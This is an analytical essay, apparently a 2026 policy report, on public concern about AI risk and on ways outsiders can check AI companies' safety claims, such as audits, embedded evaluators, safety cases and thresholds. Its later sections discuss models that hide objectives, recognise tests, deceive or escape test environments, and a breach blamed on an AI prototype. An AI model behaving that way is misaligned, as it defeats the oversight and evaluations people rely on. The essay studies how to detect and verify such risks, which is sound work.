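Some evidence suggests a real increase in concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals who worried about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

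A national average can therefore hide a large change in one group. The split between liberals and conservatives also makes it less likely that people were responding only to the evidence, since both groups could read the same warnings. President Trump had dismissed the danger, and some conservatives may have adopted his view. But the comparison covers three years, and most of the increase in liberals' concern may have come before Coxon resigned.

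### What a rise or a flat line would prove

Even if Ipsos had found a rise of 15 points, that would not show that the insiders' warnings had caused it, because worried respondents could have been reacting to other news. OpenAI had published its full report on the Hugging Face breach less than two weeks before the resignation, and people were also hearing about job losses and about data centres in their neighbourhoods.

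Ipsos also found that 69% of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. Comparing them with the other 31% would not show whether the news changed opinions, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The same problem affects a result from YouGov's 2024 poll, in which 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI worried about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

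A pollster could do better by questioning the same people in August and again in late September, then comparing how much opinions changed among those who saw the news and those who missed it. The people who missed it would show roughly what would have happened without the news. But the two groups might differ in other ways that affect how their opinions change, so this would still be weaker evidence than an experiment.

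Steady poll results also don't rule out an effect. The warnings might have moved opinion by two or three points, which most of these polls could easily miss, or reassurances from the White House might have offset them. The available evidence suggests that most of the public's fear of AI predated the September warnings, though the warnings may have increased it somewhat, particularly among liberals.

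### Fear that doesn't affect priorities

The Argument's poll found that 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of other voters. These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked the issue.

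Some respondents may have thought that extinction was a long way off, or that no politician could prevent it. Others may have answered a question they had never considered. Another YouGov poll gives some support to that explanation. In early 2026, YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that "a technology", without naming one, would end the human race, and 41% said they were. Anyone worried about AI should also have said yes, but the figure was slightly lower than the 45% who worried about AI a few weeks later. The gap may be chance, but if people had firm views on extinction, more of them would normally say yes to the broader question.

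The Argument conducted its poll in late spring, and AI may have become a higher priority since the breach at Hugging Face and the September warnings. Until somebody repeats the question, legislators can't infer from the 63% or the 73% that many people will vote on the issue.

### Believing a warning while distrusting its source

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had not much), and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% of adults (73 + 74 − 100) were therefore both concerned and distrustful.

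These findings are compatible because many people were already worried before AI company leaders spoke in September. Their fear therefore isn't evidence that they believed Amodei.

Distrust of AI companies can also make people afraid. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI partly to give themselves more power. People who think this will probably be more afraid of a powerful technology controlled by those companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People can reach that view by watching what the companies do, without relying on anyone's claims about how dangerous the models are.

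Politico asked about motives more directly. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful. This doesn't show that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", as Landymore concludes, because someone can think Amodei is sincere but wrong. The two answers also don't cover Karpf's view that Amodei is sincere but his proposals are self-serving. Respondents seem able to hold such mixed views when a poll lets them express them. In the CBS News poll, 71% said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, so at least 49% must have said the companies wanted both that and power.

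People who fear AI and distrust the companies building it have good reason to want someone else to check those companies' claims. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and 9% were opposed. The question included a drawback, that the standards might slow AI development, which makes the support more convincing. It left out who would set the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them, the details legislators were arguing about.

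### Experiments on headlines and emails

An experiment avoids the main weakness of polls because researchers randomly choose who sees the warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran one to test the common complaint that forecasts of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

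Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society (such as bias), or described its benefits. Then they asked how concerned people were about various dangers.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. YouGov's spring 2026 poll fits this pattern, with 63% very concerned about deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race.

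So a headline can change opinions, at least for a few minutes, without giving readers anything they could check. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist after readers saw a sceptic's reply. The effect may also differ outside a laboratory, where people choose what to read and many have already seen dozens of such headlines. An average change in stated concern is not evidence of a change in votes or support for any particular law.

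The result is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, because a large drop in concern about present harms would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of that size. But Kayser-Bril was writing about lawmakers, who have a limited number of working days. A senator might care as much as ever about discrimination by algorithms and still spend the available hearings on superintelligence. Researchers would need to study legislators to test that.

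*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (Policy Studies Journal, 2023), describes a field experiment on lawmakers. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. They randomly chose some to get a message built around a story and others to get one with expert information. They then tracked whether recipients engaged with the material, for example by clicking on links.

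The stories drew about as much engagement as the expert information, even on such a technical subject, and both drew more than a neutral message. This is a little discouraging for anyone who wants legislators to rely on evidence, since an advocate with a good anecdote and no data can apparently get as much attention as one with expert information.

But clicks don't show how legislators will vote. A staff member may have clicked the link, and a legislator who opens it may reject what it says. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject, and its messages were not warnings of extinction from company insiders. Legislators who now get such warnings every week may treat them differently. Some good stories can also be verified, such as the breach at Hugging Face, which the victim confirmed.

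The consultancy Engagious used that story when it tested messages on AI risk in July and August 2026. In dial tests, focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moving on to the breach, and ending with future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women.

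These were focus groups without random assignment, so they can't show which part of the message was persuasive or whether the order mattered. The message describes a confirmed breach just before a forecast that nobody can check, which may make the forecast seem more credible to listeners. Researchers could test this by giving the forecast to one group with the breach and to another without it.

### The experiment that is missing

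No published experiment appears to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI when outsiders can verify it or have confirmed it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger described in the headline. Schiff and Schiff compared the effects of stories and expert information, but outsiders cannot always check expert information. For example, they could not check Amodei's 2023 testimony on biological weapons.

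Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily and without deceiving anybody. They could describe the July 2026 breach to everyone, then have one group read only OpenAI's account and the other also read Hugging Face's earlier disclosure. They would then ask both groups whether they believed the account and whether they supported a particular law.

If 50% of the first group believed the account and the confirmation raised this to 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Two more groups could read a company's reassurance, one with outside confirmation and one without, because people may demand more evidence for one kind of claim than for the other.

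Companies that want the public to believe them would have a reason to open their evidence to outsiders if outside confirmation made their claims much more convincing. If it made no difference, they could persuade people just as well while keeping their evidence secret, and the pressure to disclose would have to come from legislators, courts or journalists. Existing polls can't show how much confirmation matters. The 86% who want independent standards say they value outside checks, but they may not notice whether a particular claim has had one.

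## Practices proposed for making risk claims checkable

Most Americans say they want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Since at least 2020, researchers have proposed ways for outsiders to check what the companies claim. Some would only require companies to describe their tests properly, while others would let outsiders see the evidence or make it illegal to lie about it.

### The programme of 2020

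In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Many companies had adopted ethical principles for AI by then, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies were following them. Brundage and his co-authors asked, among other questions, how a developer could know that its competitors weren't cutting corners. Dario Amodei's call for pacing raised the same problem six years later.

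*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a statement that could be shown to be false and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. To check a claim, outsiders also need access to that evidence, and most of the ten mechanisms the report recommends are ways of providing it. The report sorts the mechanisms into three groups.

| Group | Mechanisms | What an outsider could confirm | Main weakness |
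|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits, organised attempts to break a system, rewards for reporting flaws, shared incident reports | That somebody looked for problems, and what they found | The company often chooses who looks, and where |
| Software | Audit trails, methods for interpreting models, techniques that protect private data | What a system did before an accident, and partly why | The company usually holds the records |
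| Hardware | Secure chips, precise measurement of computing use, public computing for academics | How much computing a training run used | Computing is only a rough guide to danger |

These practices were all voluntary in 2020, and most still are. California's SB 53 now requires some incident reports, but they go to the state confidentially.

### Auditing the whole company

Audits have since become the most developed part of the programme. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway.

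The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the organisation as well as its products, since a model can do harm without being released. For example, an audit limited to OpenAI's released models would have missed the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels.

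- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors mainly examine a particular system and take a good deal of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to private information and relies less on the company's statements. It covers risks across the company, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
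- AAL-3 goes further in both respects, but nobody can yet do it.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can do this yet either.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels, and that access could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict secrecy agreement. An AI system might also summarise documents that no auditor may see, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

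A reader who hears that a model "passed an audit" needs to know the audit's assurance level. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, a company might succeed in deceiving its auditors. The conclusion also goes out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true.

Several proposals aim to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to a company they had audited, and company staff would wait before becoming auditors. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and researchers would look for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. A new body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company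 Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which Karpf compared with Anthropic's plans.

No such body exists for AI. Several co-authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which companies invite to test their models, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows. That is no reason to reject the proposal, because it would put more restrictions on those organisations than they face now.

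### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before its release misses a lot. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using the model internally. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators working inside the company can see more of this.

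Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two companies' terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access like an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
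| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
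| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but finds that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

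Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without being approved by OpenAI in advance. This rule might well lead a worried employee to say nothing. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

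Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This gives insiders bound by secrecy agreements someone to tell, but the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Both companies had promised evaluators freedom to publish, then tried to limit it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) explains that the companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One person familiar with earlier dealings said that the information a company values most can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators decide for themselves what to publish. But it can block reports from new firms, because it keeps a right to review and sign them off, according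 to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

### What redactions hid, and what they didn't

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. For a review published on 20 October, under older terms, METR read only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

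On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on far more private evidence. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

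So Anthropic removed more when it had less power over the report. METR had seen little that was secret the first time, which helps explain the difference. According to the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. That is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic could still withhold the reasons for them. Readers of the November study must therefore trust METR roughly as Hardwig's layperson trusts a physicist.

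METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo and Transluce have negotiated similar rights. These rights help readers distinguish a conclusion with published support from one that rests on hidden evidence, and they would probably embarrass a company that hid too much. Redactions don't always remove important evidence. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

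### Standard reports of dangerous tests

Most outsiders will never work inside a company, so they depend on its system cards. In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, initially benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, a developer explains

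- which threat the test is relevant to
- how the test was built and marked
- how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- how the model scored
- how people or other comparison groups scored
- how the developer got from the results to its conclusion.

An outsider can use the list to find what a risk claim leaves out. Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony on biological risks, for example, would have failed on nearly every item. A company can supply most of the missing information without publishing the dangerous questions, so an information hazard does not justify omitting the comparison group.

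STREAM lets readers confirm that a report is complete but not that it is true. Following it also doesn't make a bad test better. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Readers who see only the phrase will probably think it means more.

### Safety cases

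A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, applies the idea to advanced AI and describes four kinds of argument: the system can't cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls would prevent one, the system could cause one but reliably won't, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

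Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. Its section on misaligned models has eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models and tests of their behaviour. It describes the misalignment as "unlikely" in two of the smaller claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

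Whether four modest claims add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are, as with Goldman's expert witnesses. If a reader starts at even odds that the model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if it isn't, then four independent pieces are together 81 times (3⁴) as likely, and the reader's estimate of the chance of misalignment falls from 50% to about 1%. If all four reflect the same fact, they are together only three times as likely, and the estimate falls to 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the claims at once.

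The main advantage of a safety case is that critics can identify the step they doubt, which they can't do with a bare statement that the model is safe. METR did this with Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research was low. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR (2026) found that this evidence did not support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

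A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the manufacturer had completed a safety case for it and there had been an independent adviser. An official inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies are even more tempted to start from the conclusion they want, because they write the safety case while preparing to sell the model.

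### Thresholds set in advance

A developer can commit in advance to a threshold, meaning a test result or ability that will trigger stronger precautions. Outsiders can then check whether the developer kept its promise, and the developer will find it harder to explain away an alarming result.

This works only if people can agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August report and a lot of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic thought they had not. Outsiders without the data are unlikely to be able to settle that disagreement.

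Anthropic had also changed two of its thresholds since its previous risk report, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold written before anyone understands a danger is likely to be a bad one. But a company that writes, interprets and revises its own threshold can avoid ever crossing it. To check for this, an outsider needs the old and new wording and the dates of both the change and the test results.

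### Forecasts with scores

Anyone can check a forecast that a definite event will happen by a set date, and scoring many such forecasts gives a forecaster a track record. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability q but reports p. Their expected score is

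q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. For example, a researcher who privately thinks there is a 5% chance of a major AI-run cyberattack next year expects a score of 0.0475 for reporting 5%. If they report 30% to attract attention, they expect 0.11.

Few people who warn about AI have anything to lose from a bad forecasting score, and a frightening estimate may bring in more publicity than an accurate one. Many warnings are also conditional. Nobody can score a forecast about releasing a model without safeguards if the company keeps the safeguards on. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also showed that a forecaster's good record on short-term questions reveals little about who is right on extinction.

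### Statements under legal penalty

Penalties for false statements may discourage lies even when outsiders can't see the evidence. Under US federal law, a witness who lies to Congress under oath about something important can go to prison for up to five years. Sworn testimony is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a post on X. Such testimony could help check Jacob Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private. It wouldn't establish whether the fear is justified, since a witness who is sincerely wrong commits no crime.

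Securities law goes further, because it also covers some misleading omissions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a document offering shares can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A company that told investors it believed its safeguards were adequate could be liable if it had hidden that its own testers disagreed.

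Warnings in these documents are less informative. Companies list every risk they can think of because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. A company with harmless models would probably also write that AI might cause serious harm, so by Goldman's arithmetic the ratio is close to 1. A specific admission is more informative. If a company wrote that its models "could" escape from a test environment when it knew that they already had, investors might be able to sue, because courts have allowed suits against companies that presented something that had happened as a mere possibility.

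In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News said the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

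Unlike a journalist or a researcher, the commission can compel a company to hand over documents. It has also long required advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they make them, so a company that advertised its model as safe would have to show what it had relied on. The agency normally keeps evidence from its investigations confidential, though, and the public may see it only if the case reaches court, and perhaps not all of it then. Because the law is about deceiving consumers, it applies more readily to a reassurance in an advertisement than to an essay about extinction. As with SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, someone must first suspect that a statement is false.

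### What tests of behaviour can't show

Nearly all these practices depend at some point on tests of what models do. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that such tests can't support the claims that matter most.

1. Laws and standards increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't begin to escape control and has only limited power to cause catastrophe.
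2. Companies mostly answer with tests of the model's outputs.
3. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same outputs as a model that never had one.
4. Therefore the outputs can't show that the objective is absent, however good the test is.

They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. For each of 21 laws, standards and policies, they also compare the access that the evidence seems to assume with the access that evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the audit gap, and rate SB 53's gap as one that current tools can't close.

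Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to limit the weight they give to behavioural tests, and they want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that searches this activity for a pattern associated with, for example, deception. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

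Those figures are less impressive when deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them would also flag 999 honest responses, so only about 9% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive. Researchers also need examples of deception to build a probe, and a model might deceive in a way they haven't thought of. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't yet good enough to replace behavioural tests.

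The first step of Seth and Sankarapu's argument overstates what SB 53 requires, since the law doesn't ask developers to prove that a model lacks hidden objectives. They also list civil penalties among the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped, but SB 53 kept smaller civil penalties.

The fourth step is correct that passing a test can't prove a model has no hidden objective, but a pass can still be evidence against one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A harmless model would pass the test 99% of the time, while a model with a hidden objective would pass 60% of the time because it doesn't always detect the test. A pass then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 6%. If a model with a hidden objective always detected the test, it would pass as often as a harmless model, and a pass would leave the chance at 10%. Nobody knows which case is closer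 for a given model.

Access has improved since May. METR's staff at Anthropic see far more than most evaluators did in 2025, and Goodfire is examining the internal activity of OpenAI's models. But even an evaluator with access to every file still needs a method that can detect a well-hidden objective.

Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, so their argument counts against reassurances more than against warnings.

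### Rewriting a warning

If a company announces that "our next model could be catastrophic", no event would show the claim to be false. The company could instead make a claim with six parts, as in this invented example.

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Capability | With its safeguards off, the model can take full control of a company network while professional defenders try to stop it |
| Test | Twenty attempts on a simulated network that the company hasn't seen, at no more than $10,000 each |
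| Threshold | At least 5 successes |
| Date | By 30 June 2027 |
| Confidence | 70% |
| Outside checker | The UK's AI Security Institute, which chooses the network and publishes the result whatever it is |

On 1 July 2027 anyone could look up whether the model had reached the threshold. If it hadn't, the company would risk embarrassment and couldn't blame critics for not having access. The company could also publish a hash commitment to the model's weights, so that the institute could later confirm that the released version was the one submitted.

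Chance still has a little influence on whether a model reaches the threshold. A model with a long-run success rate of 10% would get 5 or more successes in about 4% of such tests, and one with a rate of 40% would do so in about 95%. At a true rate of 25%, the chance is about 59%, so a borderline result would be weak evidence.

A rival could rewrite "our next model is safe" in the same way, but checking that claim would take a much bigger test. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, the institute would need about 300 failures in a row, which could cost up to $3 million.

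The outside checker could verify the rewritten claim about the network, but a good deal of the original warning would still be beyond anyone's reach. The institute can't establish that

- the simulated network resembles the hospitals and power companies that people are worried about
- criminals would get hold of the model without its safeguards
- an attack would grow into a catastrophe before anyone stopped it
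- a model that failed was doing its best
- 70% was the right figure, since a single result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

Some readers would think the company had backed down by replacing a frightening claim with a duller one, but legislators could act on the duller claim without first agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. In June 2027, for example, they could decide whether hospital operators need help with their defences.

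### Judging the checker

Most people can't assess a simulated cyberattack any better than they can assess the original warning. But if an outside body has run the test, they can ask whether to trust that body. This is Goldman's problem of choosing between experts, made easier because much of the relevant information is public and written in ordinary language.

Outside evaluators differ in how much they depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR relies on donations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

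Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to the companies they check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The lack of independent authority is the more serious problem. Readers can allow for friendships that are disclosed, but an evaluator that can lose access at any time has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

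METR's disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its endorsements are informative. Suppose an evaluator endorses 95% of a company's true claims and 90% of its false ones. If a reader initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, an endorsement should raise that probability only to 51%. If the evaluator endorses just 30% of the false claims, an endorsement should raise it to 76%. METR rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report and questioned the company's judgement about a threshold in August, so it isn't simply a reflector in Goldman's sense, meaning someone who endorses claims whether or not they are true. However, in both cases it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded, just before a valuable release, that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

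Readers will find it hardest to judge an evaluator's competence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second evaluator who repeats the work with different methods and funding would give a layperson a reason other than reputation to trust the first. In most of these programmes, only one organisation examines each question, and a second would need the company's permission.
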